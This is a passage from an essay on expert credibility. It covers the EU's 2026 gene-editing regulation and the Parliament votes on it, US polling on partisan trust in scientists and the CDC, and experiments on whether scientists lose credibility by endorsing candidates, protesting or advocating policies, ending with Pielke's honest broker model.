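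The regulation creates two categories of plants (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques*, 2026). Category 1 covers plants that breeders could in principle have produced by conventional methods. These are exempt from the GM rules, and only their seeds need a label. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These still require authorisation, tracing and labelling, and countries can still ban farmers from growing them. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make known insecticides cannot be in category 1. The new rules should apply from mid-2028.

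The Council, where national governments vote, approved the text on 21 April 2026. Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of GM crops, reports in *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) that 18 of the 27 governments voted in favour, representing 66.59% of the EU's population, above the 65% threshold. France had recently dropped its opposition, and without its support the text would have failed. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the European Union, 2026).

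The Socialists, the Greens and the Left group then tried to reopen the text in the European Parliament with 37 amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs to vote in plenary on amendments tabled by left-wing groups*. Meunier's *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (2026) explains that each amendment needed an absolute majority of the Parliament's 720 seats and that none got one, though some came close. On 17 June the Parliament's president declared the Council's text approved without amendments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reported 431 votes for the regulation, 201 against and 29 abstentions. Since the text could pass without a final vote, those figures may come from the vote on a motion to reject it.

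A vote on one amendment that day shows how the political groups divided. The amendment received 269 votes for and 357 against (HowTheyVote.eu, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). It probably concerned detection, because it would have added a requirement at the point in the text where Clergeau (2026), a French Socialist, had proposed making companies supply methods for detecting category 1 plants. The table compares this vote with two others. In April 2024, the Parliament voted to formally adopt its position on the Commission's proposal (HowTheyVote.eu, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2024). In July 2026, members voted on whether to object to renewed approval for an older kind of GM maize (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*, 2026). Each figure is the share of a group's voting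 members who took the side more favourable to the technology.

| Political group | For the gene-editing law, April 2024 | Against the amendment, June 2026 | Against the objection to GM maize, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Greens | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 41% | 21% | 6% |
| Renew (liberal) | 86% | 84% | 55% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 77% | 85% | 64% |
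| European Conservatives and Reformists | 54% | 73% | 20% |
| Patriots (nationalist right) | Not yet formed | 78% | 18% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | Not yet formed | 8% | 0% |
| All voting members | 55% | 54% | 29% |

The Parliament's vote on gene editing split nearly along left-right lines, except that the most right-wing group voted with the Greens. Nationality mattered too, with 55% of German members and 16% of Spanish ones supporting the amendment. A few weeks later the Parliament objected to the GM maize by 460 votes to 189, and this time most of the nationalist right voted with the Greens. The maize was a cross that included NK603, the variety used in Séralini's experiment. Fear of GM products doesn't fully explain the vote, because some members also object to how the Commission approves them.

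Europe therefore changed its law without winning most of its politicians over to GM crops. Supporters of the regulation instead persuaded them that gene-edited plants were different. Silvia Sardone told the Parliament on behalf of the Patriots that they "remain opposed" to GM organisms but that the new techniques were "entirely different". The regulation also kept weedkiller tolerance and built-in insecticide, the traits most closely tied to the old dispute, out of the lightly regulated category. Avoiding a controversy in this way may be easier than settling it, at least when the new technology really differs from the old one.

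The opponents' main argument had also changed. In 2024 the Parliament had asked for labels on the plants and a ban on patenting them, but the final text included neither a patent ban nor a requirement to label food on sale. The amendments described in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation* (Bosse, 2026) were about patents. Friends of the Earth Europe warned that Bayer, Corteva and BASF could claim ownership of traits that also occur in nature. Legislators can bargain over patents more easily than over whether a food is unnatural, and the regulation provides for a public patent database and a voluntary code of conduct.

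Looser rules will not remove the hostility that made field trials expensive. Italy eased its own rules on such trials in 2023. University of Milan researchers planted the country's first gene-edited rice the following spring, and vandals destroyed it within weeks.

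## Which Americans lost trust in experts, and when

The conflicts over climate change and vaccines could have reduced public trust in experts generally, or only on the disputed subjects. Polls can help show which, if they measure trust in science, scientists, government agencies and particular findings separately. In October 2025, 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. That figure was a poor guide to their views on particular vaccines, because far more Republicans trusted routine childhood vaccines and far fewer trusted COVID-19 vaccines for children.

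Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, asked about scientists rather than science because "science" can bring to mind methods, institutions or individual people. In their survey, 75% of people agreed that scientific methods are the best way to find out whether something is true, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest. *Does medium matter?* (2026) describes a similar difference in the United States, where conservatives' trust in scientists has declined while nearly everyone still believes in science.

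Expert credibility is the degree to which people believe that experts are competent, honest and acting in the public interest. Most American polls measure only part of it. Pew Research Center asks how confident people are that scientists act in the public's best interests, which leaves out competence. The General Social Survey's question is about "the people running" the scientific community, so some respondents may think of officials and university presidents.

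### Fifty years of answers

The General Social Survey has asked its question since 1973, with three answers: "a great deal" of confidence, "only some" and "hardly any". Americans' overall confidence has changed little. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% for half a century, although the share with a great deal fell sharply in 2022.

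Although this total was stable, confidence in science fell among conservatives. In *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, the sociologist Gordon Gauchat (2012) analysed the answers of about 30,000 people from 1974 to 2010. Conservatives began the period with more confidence than liberals or moderates and ended it with less than either. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence fell from 48% to 35% (WGBH, 2012), while liberals and moderates hardly changed. Gauchat also tested whether conservatives had lost confidence suddenly, either after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 or under George W. Bush, but a gradual decline fitted the data better.

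Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project objected that this result depends on one possible answer to one part of one survey question. A conservative who moved from "a great deal" to "only some" did not necessarily stop trusting scientists. This is a good reason not to describe conservatives in 2010 as hostile to science, but it doesn't explain why conservatives' answers changed and liberals' didn't. Gauchat also compared the question with a wider set of questions about science from 2006 to 2010, and thought it a reasonable measure of a favourable attitude.

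Republicans lost confidence in science later than conservatives did. Gauchat found no difference between the parties in average confidence from 1974 to 2010. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says Republicans were the more trusting party until about 2000 and fell behind Democrats around 2008. The delay makes sense because many conservatives were still Democrats in the 1970s and 1980s, so a loss of confidence among conservatives would have lowered average confidence in both parties.

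The party gap was still modest in 2018, when 51% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence. By 2021 the figures were 64% and 34%, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022), so the gap had grown from 9 points to 30. The survey changed its methods in 2021 because of the pandemic, which may have exaggerated the jump. However, *Rapidly Diverging Public Trust in Science in the United States* (Smith and Milkoreit, 2024) also describes a slow divergence by political views from the 1990s and a rapid one after 2018. Liberals became more trusting as conservatives became less so.

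### The fall after April 2020

Pew began asking its question later, but its results show more precisely when Republicans' trust changed. The table's figures come from Brian Kennedy and Emma Kikuchi's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026).

| Date | Republicans, at least a fair amount | Democrats, at least a fair amount | Republicans, a great deal | Democrats, a great deal |
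|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 85% | 91% | 27% | 52% |
| November 2020 | 77% | 91% | 22% | 55% |
| December 2021 | 63% | 90% | 13% | 43% |
| October 2023 | 61% | 86% | 11% | 37% |
| October 2025 | 65% | 90% | 13% | 44% |

The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell by 22 points in 20 months and has barely moved since. The first and last rows show no change among Democrats, but the share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence fell by 18 points between November 2020 and October 2023 and has recovered less than half of that.

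Two-thirds of Republicans still have some confidence in scientists. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Democrats think the party divide in trust is more than twice its real size. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 76% of Republicans said government investment in research was usually worthwhile, though 54% thought private investment alone would produce enough progress.

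### Trust in other countries

Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023, soon after the worst of the pandemic. They asked 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, good intentions and openness to other views, and combined the answers into a trust score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country had a low score. The United States was in the top third. Most people (78%) said scientists were qualified, but only 42% said scientists paid attention to what others thought.

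The researchers could not confirm that people in different countries used the scale in the same way, so small differences between countries mean little. The broad finding of high trust is more secure, because other international polls also rank scientists among the most trusted professions. Still, trust may have fallen during the pandemic and remained high afterward. Pearson cites a British survey in which 84% of people had at least some trust in science, but the share who trusted it "a lot" had fallen from 63% in 2020 to 34%.

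Political views predicted trust in scientists in only a minority of the countries Cologna and colleagues studied. They found no credible link with left–right position in 41 countries, or with liberal or conservative views in 48. People on the right trusted scientists less in several countries in Europe and North America, but more in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa. Religious people trusted scientists slightly more on average, and clearly more in Turkey, Bangladesh and Malaysia. This variation is evidence that neither conservatism nor religion by itself makes people distrust scientists. The researchers suggest that party leaders' attitudes may explain the differences better than their supporters' beliefs do, but they did not test this.

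### Did the voters change, or the parties?

Schulman and colleagues attribute much of the American party gap to partisan sorting. For half a century, religious people, people without degrees, rural residents, women, Black Americans and poorer people have trusted scientists less than others have. Many religious and less educated voters moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, and many graduates moved the other way. James Druckman, one of the researchers, dates the first big shifts to the civil rights era and the Reagan years, according to the Center for Political Studies' *James Druckman presents the Miller-Converse Lecture* (2026). These voters mostly changed party for reasons unrelated to science, but they kept their opinion of scientists.

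Sorting explains why Democrats became more trusting as Republicans became less so, which conservative anger alone does not. It also fits the slow growth of the gap before 2018. But it cannot have produced the fall in Republicans' confidence after April 2020, when 85% of them were confident in scientists. For departures alone to bring that share down to 63% by December 2021, nearly 60 of every 100 Republicans, all of them confident in scientists, would have had to leave the party, and far fewer did.

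Education also accounts for only a small part of the present gap between Democrats and Republicans. In Pew's latest survey, 37% of graduates and 23% of other adults had a great deal of confidence in scientists. Suppose the two groups were the same size, with 70% of graduates Democrats and 70% of the others Republicans, which is a sharper divide than the United States has. If party made no difference of its own, Democrats would then be only about six points ahead, but the actual gap was 31 points. Differences in religion would add to the six points, but probably not enough to explain the rest. Democrats without degrees were also more likely to have a great deal of confidence than Republicans with degrees, by 37% to 15%.

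Gauchat's study supports the same conclusion for the years before 2010. Conservatives had not become less educated, and those with degrees lost confidence along with the rest. Frequent churchgoers also became less trusting, so the differences between social groups changed somewhat.

Druckman's lecture also offered evidence that suggests differences in trust between states are long-standing. A measure of each state's trust in scientists in 2020 predicted its rate of deaths from car accidents in 1994, and even in 1960. The high-trust states were spread across both parties in 1976, but mostly voted Democratic by 2016. However, distrust of scientists is unlikely to cause many car accidents, so the measure probably also picks up poverty, long rural roads and other lasting differences between states. These could also explain part of the measure's link with COVID-19 deaths.

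### A wider loss of trust

Pearson notes that public confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials, like confidence in scientists, fell between 2020 and 2023. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, told Pearson that the trend for science looks very much like those for other institutions.

A general loss of trust in institutions probably explains part of the overall fall, including the weaker enthusiasm among Democrats. It doesn't explain the party gap, because it should affect both parties. Druckman found that the parties are further apart on scientists than on the Supreme Court, organised religion or the military. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that trust and distrust in science have both increased, which also fits poorly with a general decline.

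### Politicians, rules and mistakes

Gauchat favours a political explanation. From the 1970s, government agencies increasingly used science to regulate business, and the conservative movement built its own think tanks and media, which presented universities and scientists as a liberal elite. He told Pearson that in the mid-1990s some politicians began to mobilise voters who already resented higher education. This explanation fits the gradual decline in trust among conservatives, but so would any cause that grew slowly over the same decades.

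In 2020, President Trump attacked scientists, especially Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert. *Study finds American trust in scientific expertise survived polarization* (2024) describes an analysis of surveys from 1957 to 2020, which concluded that the attacks increased the division between the parties but left Americans' basic confidence in science intact. The surveys ended too soon to settle whether the attacks reduced trust. According to Pew, Republicans' confidence fell 8 points between April and November 2020, and another 14 by December 2021. The attacks may have taken time to have an effect, but Republicans may also have become more suspicious of scientists once a Democratic president was relying on them.

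Dislike of pandemic rules fits that timing well. Jamieson argues that people often object to the policies that follow from science more than to the science itself, which is close to solution aversion. Closing schools and businesses did real harm, and Druckman noted that children lost more learning in the states that trusted scientists most, probably because those states kept schools closed longer. But Republican confidence did not recover after the rules ended, so if the rules caused the fall, their effect has outlasted them. The rules also cannot explain the gap that already existed in 2018.

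Experts made mistakes that gave people some reason to trust them less. American health officials said early in 2020 that healthy people did not need masks, and the CDC reversed this advice in April. A year later, Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and her agency corrected her within days. Jamieson thinks that scientists lost some trust by failing to say that their conclusions might change. Political statements by scientists and journals may also have reduced trust.

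Republicans and Democrats heard the same mistaken advice, so the mistakes alone would not explain why Republicans lost so much more confidence. They would explain the difference if Republicans already trusted the experts less, or heard more about the errors from the media they used. Few studies have measured how much each of these causes contributed, and Smith and Milkoreit conclude that existing theories do not fully explain the recent divergence. Sorting is the best-supported explanation for the slow change before 2018. The later, sudden change looks like a reaction to the pandemic and its politics, but the polls cannot separate the effects of the politicians' attacks, the rules and the mistakes, because all three came in the same two years.

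### Trust in the CDC

Trust in a government agency can change much faster and depends more on who is in charge. Early in the pandemic, majorities in both parties trusted the CDC's information about the virus, according to KFF. Republican trust then fell steeply, while Democratic trust held up until Trump returned to office and made Kennedy health secretary.

In a March and April 2026 survey of 2,205 adults by the de Beaumont Foundation (2026) and Harvard's school of public health, 34% of Democrats said they trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 92% a year earlier. KFF had asked a different question in January, how much people trusted the CDC to provide reliable information on vaccines, and 55% of Democrats said at least a fair amount.

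| Group | Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2025 | Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2026 | KFF, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | 55% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | 46% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | 43% |
| All adults | 77% | 50% | 47% |

The two 2026 polls found nearly the same levels of trust in the CDC among independents and the public as a whole, but differed on which party trusts it more. Sampling error is too small to explain differences of more than 20 points. Timing might explain part of the gap, because a judge blocked the new vaccine schedule three days before the later poll began. But in KFF's July 2026 summary, similar shares of both parties still trusted the agency for health information.

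The wording is a more likely reason. A Democrat who rejects the CDC's new recommendations may still think that most of what it publishes about vaccines is accurate, since career scientists wrote much of it before 2025. A Republican may welcome the agency's advice under Trump but still be suspicious of anything it publishes about vaccines. Respondents would therefore think of the new leadership when asked about "recommendations" and of an older argument when asked about "vaccine information". A pollster could check this by asking the same people both questions.

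Many Democrats seem to have reacted to what the CDC did, and not only to who ran it. Kennedy was already health secretary in the spring of 2025, when 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations. Their trust fell sharply over the following year, as he replaced the vaccine committee and the agency cut its list of routine vaccines. In the 2026 poll, 68% of all adults agreed that federal health agencies' recommendations were too influenced by leaders' personal beliefs. Republicans' trust in the CDC, meanwhile, rose only four points, even though their own party now ran it.

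Democrats' confidence in scientists held steady, at 88% in October 2024 and 90% a year later, so they evidently distinguished scientists from a government agency that employs them. Republicans' confidence in scientists has not recovered similarly, even with their party in power. Between 2025 and 2026, trust also fell in state health departments, from 80% to 66%, and in local ones, from 82% to 70%, although Kennedy runs neither.

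### Credibility among policymakers

Furnas, LaPira and Wang measured how policymakers use research by counting citations to scientific papers in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. The share of documents citing at least one paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020.

Furnas and colleagues found that documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science on average 196 more times in the next two-year Congress. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. The gap between think tanks matters because governments get much of their research second-hand.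 *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) reports that think tanks were the source governments cited most for science-based policy information in 13 of 17 issue areas.

The parties also cited different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the papers appeared in documents from both sides, about half of what Furnas and colleagues would expect if party made no difference. Differences in subject do not fully explain this. The Urban Institute, on the left, and the Employment Policies Institute, on the right, each published a document on the minimum wage. One mainly cited research on who gains from a higher wage, and the other mainly cited research on job losses. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. The overlap between the parties has stayed about the same for 25 years, so it was already low before ordinary Republicans lost confidence in scientists.

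A citation is weak evidence of trust, because people often cite a paper to support what they had already decided. Committee documents also include statements by witnesses, most of whom the majority party chooses, so a committee's citation count partly reflects whom it invited. Scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest Democrats, which would give Republicans fewer useful papers to cite. Furnas and colleagues checked whether Republicans hold more hearings for show or call more witnesses from outside research, and found no sign of either.

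They also surveyed about 3,500 people involved in policy, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists, on how much they trusted scientists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Only 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely. Congress often asks the National Academies for neutral advice, but 23% of Republicans called them very trustworthy on public policy, compared with 61% of Democrats. In both parties, likely voters trusted scientists less than these policy insiders did.

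Some research reaches both parties. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked at papers with at least two citations in policy documents. Both parties had cited 6.7% of them, compared with the 14.1% expected if party played no part. The shared papers tended to be older and more prominent among scientists, so policymakers may come to agree on research only after it has become well established. Many were about taxation, drug prices or the cost of health care, and few were about the environment, race or gender. Computer science had one of the lowest rates of any field, at 20% to 25% of the expected rate.

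## Whether scientists lose credibility by taking political positions

Republicans' confidence in scientists was already falling when *Nature*, *Scientific American* and *The Lancet* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 election. *Scientific American* and *The Lancet* had never endorsed a candidate before. Polls cannot isolate the effect of these endorsements, but researchers can run experiments in which they show a political statement to only some participants and then compare the two groups' trust.

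A climate scientist might report that droughts have grown longer, recommend a carbon tax, endorse a presidential candidate, or post an opinion about abortion. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, argued in 2014 that public statements like these lie on a scale, and that scientists risk more credibility the more their statements depend on their own values. Experiments broadly support him, although the effect also depends on the audience's politics.

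### Reporting findings and recommending policies

Scientists can lose some people's trust just by reporting a result. Hicks and Lobato repeated an experiment on whether scientists lose trust when they disclose their values. They found no loss of trust from disclosure, but they found evidence that trust depended on the scientist's conclusion. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that Republicans thought economists less credible when the economists posted politically charged research that clashed with Republican views.

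Recommending a policy seems to add little to this risk, at least when the policy is popular. In the best-known experiment, by John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), more than 1,200 American adults read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The posts represented six levels of advocacy. Neither Wilson nor his colleagues lost credibility with five of the six posts, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a post in favour of nuclear power.

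This exception suggests that people objected to a particular remedy, not to a scientist recommending one. A second experiment from the same university, published later in 2017, also suggests this. A scientist who wrote newspaper articles suggesting education campaigns was seen as more credible than one who only gave information, but this advantage disappeared when he called for regulation.

Kotcher's team ran the experiment in 2014, when the parties were closer in their trust of scientists, and one mild Facebook post is a weak provocation. Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary, but *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes him warning that scientists should not take them as a "green light" to say anything they like.

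Protest is riskier for scientists' credibility. In one experiment in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans read about two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave interviews and wrote for the general public. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, and agreed with both about equally. A second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking freight trains with one who taught and organised lectures. Participants rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the other's. They also trusted the activist's whole field less, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. People on the left reacted less strongly to the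 activism.

The profiles differed in more than protest, however. The activist in the first experiment said he or she saw no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to be a "neutral expert". In the second, the scientist who did not protest gave students "evidence-based information". Some of the penalty may therefore have been for seeming biased rather than for protesting. In an earlier experiment, scientists who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling were no less credible than scientists who only endorsed it. That experiment did not include a scientist who took no position, so it could not test whether endorsing the protest had already lowered their credibility.

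### Endorsing a candidate

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden on 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot of the original. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the two groups using only the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Trump.

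The table shows the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 would take a person from the middle to about the bottom fifth, while a fall of 0.15 would barely move them.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
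| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All the effects on Trump supporters were statistically significant. Among Biden supporters only the first was.

The loss of trust also changed what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading fast, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the journal's design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

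Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had made one. The surprised supporters seem to have learned something new about the journal and revised their opinion of it, as the trusted-source account predicts. If the message had merely annoyed people by reminding them of politics, the two groups should have reacted alike.

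In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature*. They found weaker evidence that Trump supporters also lost trust in scientists generally.

New data have strengthened the case for a wider effect. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 people. Participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with extracts from its actual statement on the 2020 or 2024 election. Those who read the extracts trusted science less. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and moderates, so the loss was not limited to people who already opposed the journals' candidate. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides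 during an election*, an early account of the 2020 experiments, describes the effects as small.

Both teams measured trust right after people read about an endorsement, so neither knows how long the loss lasted. Their results show how an endorsement can affect trust among people who hear about it, but not how many Americans heard about *Nature*'s.

### Political views unconnected with research

Many scientists give political opinions unrelated to their work. Alabrese and colleagues used a language model to classify Twitter posts by 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

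The researchers then showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists, each with a Twitter biography and a real post that was either political or neutral. They randomly varied each scientist's sex, field, seniority and university. The table shows how much more or less credible people found each partisan scientist than the neutral one.

| Scientist | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
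|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. Democrats judged scientists from the other political side more harshly than Republicans did, so conservatives are not the only people who judge experts by their politics.

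Each type of scientist had only one biography and one post, so the 39% penalty may partly reflect the content of the strong Republican's post. Yet 135 journalists, most of them liberals, saw the biographies without any posts and rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist, and the strong Democrat only 5% less. Journalists' preferences matter because journalists help decide which scientists the public hears from.

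In a survey of 128 scientists, Alabrese and colleagues found that most thought it more acceptable for scientists to comment on their own field than on other subjects. But in the main experiment, a scientist whose field matched the subject of the post was no more credible than one whose field did not. The experiment was not designed to test this, so a matching field could still make real experts more credible when they discuss their own results.

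### What scientists' own politics are

American scientists mostly support Democrats. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* (Kaurov and colleagues, 2022) found from federal records that less than 10% of scientists' political donations had gone to Republicans in recent years. The imbalance was smaller in the past. It also appears among scientists in the energy sector, so the politics of universities cannot fully explain it.

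Political donors are a poor sample of scientists. Kaurov points out in *Scientists' political donations reflect polarization in academia* that most people never give to a candidate and that many academics call themselves moderates. The sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons surveyed American professors in 2006 and found slightly more moderates than liberals, though a moderate can still vote for Democrats at every election.

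The public did not always know this. In 2009, 64% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they saw scientists as neither liberal nor conservative, and only 20% saw them as liberal. Kaurov now describes a widespread perception that scientists are politically opposed to the people who trust science least. Events such as the March for Science, a set of rallies in April 2017, may have contributed. The march's organisers called it non-partisan and more than 100 scientific organisations endorsed it, but Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* cites a survey of 110 scientists who attended, of whom about 72% were Democrats and one was a Republican. A survey taken before and after the march found that liberals came to like scientists more and conservatives came to like them less.

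If people already assume that scientists are Democrats, a scientific body cannot look neutral just by keeping quiet. It may also lose less credibility by taking a position, since Trump supporters who expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate reacted less when they learned that it had.

### The case for abstaining

Scientists are useful to political debate because people with opposing values can settle a factual question if they trust the same expert. The argument for keeping scientists out of politics is that taking sides puts this trust at risk. Cory Clark and Bo Winegard argue in Skeptic's *Can We Still Trust the Experts?* that science earned its authority by giving people good information, and that scientists lose that authority when they tell people how to live.

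In the survey by Cologna and colleagues, 54% of people across 68 countries supported advocacy by scientists and only 20% opposed it. Americans are more divided, with 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans saying in a 2024 Pew report that scientists should take an active part in policy debates. Staying out of these debates would therefore suit most Republicans but disappoint most Democrats.

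The next premise is that scientists lose the trust of people who disagree with their political statements. There is good evidence that this happens when scientists make endorsements, write partisan posts or protest illegally, but weak evidence that it happens when they recommend a popular policy.

The argument also assumes that colleagues who said nothing lose trust, because if only the speaker did, advocacy would still be up to each scientist. The experiments on endorsements and on civil disobedience support this assumption, though the effects on colleagues are much smaller than those on the speaker. Kotcher's study found no effect on colleagues.

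Pielke gives an example from the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down nuclear missiles. Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences at the time, later told Pielke, in 2006, that about 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the plan. Press believed that politicians would dismiss any report the Academy wrote, so it never did a study. This account relies on Press's memory two decades later. The American Physical Society, a professional body for physicists, did publish a long technical study of the proposed laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987, but Congress would normally have asked the Academy.

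Finally, the argument depends on political statements achieving little in return. *Nature*'s endorsement persuaded almost nobody in Zhang's experiment, and the study of drilling protests found little sign that scientists' involvement raised support for climate policy. But protest may work in ways that such experiments don't measure. Thürmer and colleagues note that some activists want media attention and pressure on politicians more than public approval.

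### Replies to the case for abstaining

One argument for taking political positions is that silence leaves the public debate to people with something to sell. Organised campaigns to cast doubt on the science of tobacco and climate change show that this danger is real. *Political economist tests the impact of the journal Nature* (2023) mentions an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors discussed Zhang's study. They maintained that a journal should speak out when a candidate threatens science, and in 2024 *Nature* endorsed Kamala Harris. But a journal can correct a candidate's false statements about vaccines without telling readers how to vote, so the danger of silence is a poor reason for endorsements, though it is a good reason for scientists to talk about evidence and policy.

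Advocacy might also raise trust among people who agree with it, and liberals did view scientists more favorably after the March for Science. But in the controlled experiments, the gains were tiny. On one measure, Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose about an eighth as much as Trump supporters' trust fell, and Democrats thought a Democratic scientist no more credible than a neutral one. Even a larger gain would come among people who mostly trusted scientists already, and it would widen the partisan gap.

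A stronger reply is that scientists' statements have little effect on trust compared with years of party cues. Short messages seldom change trust much. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* describes an experiment in which none of five messages raised conservatives' trust, including one that presented scientists as patriotic and traditional.

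A rough calculation from Zhang's figures suggests that endorsements explain only a small part of the fall in Republicans' confidence in scientists, from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021. If every Republican had heard about an endorsement and lost as much trust in scientists as Zhang's Trump supporters did, about 0.15 standard deviations, the share would have dropped only to about 81%, assuming trust follows a bell curve. Most Republicans probably never heard about the endorsements, so the real effect was probably smaller.

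This calculation leaves out what politicians and broadcasters did with the endorsements. Conservative media reported them widely, and commentators can more easily call scientists partisan when a famous journal has backed a candidate. Scientists' statements and party cues may therefore reinforce each other in ways that a single experiment cannot measure.

The evidence makes a good case for journals and academies to stop endorsing candidates, because endorsements reduce trust in them and gain the candidates almost no votes. The case for telling individual scientists not to recommend policies is much weaker. Pielke similarly defends scientists' freedom to speak politically, and speaks politically himself, but thinks an institution that claims to serve the whole public should not campaign against part of it.

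### The honest broker

Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* describes alternatives to both silence and advocacy. A pure scientist does research without considering its use in politics. A science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice by arguing for one option. An honest broker widens the choice by setting out many options and their likely consequences, and leaves the decision to others. On climate change, an advocate might campaign for a carbon tax, while a broker would compare the tax with tradable permits, nuclear power, research subsidies and better flood defences.

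Offering several remedies may also limit solution aversion. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) compared the honest broker with the "epistocrat", who treats expert knowledge as settling the political decision. They tested both roles in three German disputes, over school closures, domestic flights and the shooting of wolves. Separating scientific claims from political ones reduced distrust. Germany's parties are less divided over science than America's, so the approach might do less in the United States than its supporters hope.

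A list of options can mislead if one of them is clearly worse than the rest. Suppose a pupil catches measles and 50 of his schoolmates are unvaccinated. Health officials could offer those children the vaccine within three days, which can still prevent the disease. They could also keep the children at home for three weeks or give them vitamin A. The choice between vaccinating the children and keeping them at home depends partly on how much people value schooling and parents' wishes. Vitamin A can help children who already have measles, but it doesn't prevent infection.

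In this case, an honest broker can list vitamin A, if parents are asking about it, and say plainly that it will not stop an outbreak, because the role does not require a scientist to treat every option as equally good. Whether an option achieves its aim is a question of fact, but choosing between lost schooling and a higher risk of infection takes a value judgement, which the broker leaves to parents and officials.

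Pielke also accepts that some decisions need no broker. In his example, a group of people learns that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so a reliable warning is all they need to decide what to do. Measles would be similar if every parent trusted warnings about it.

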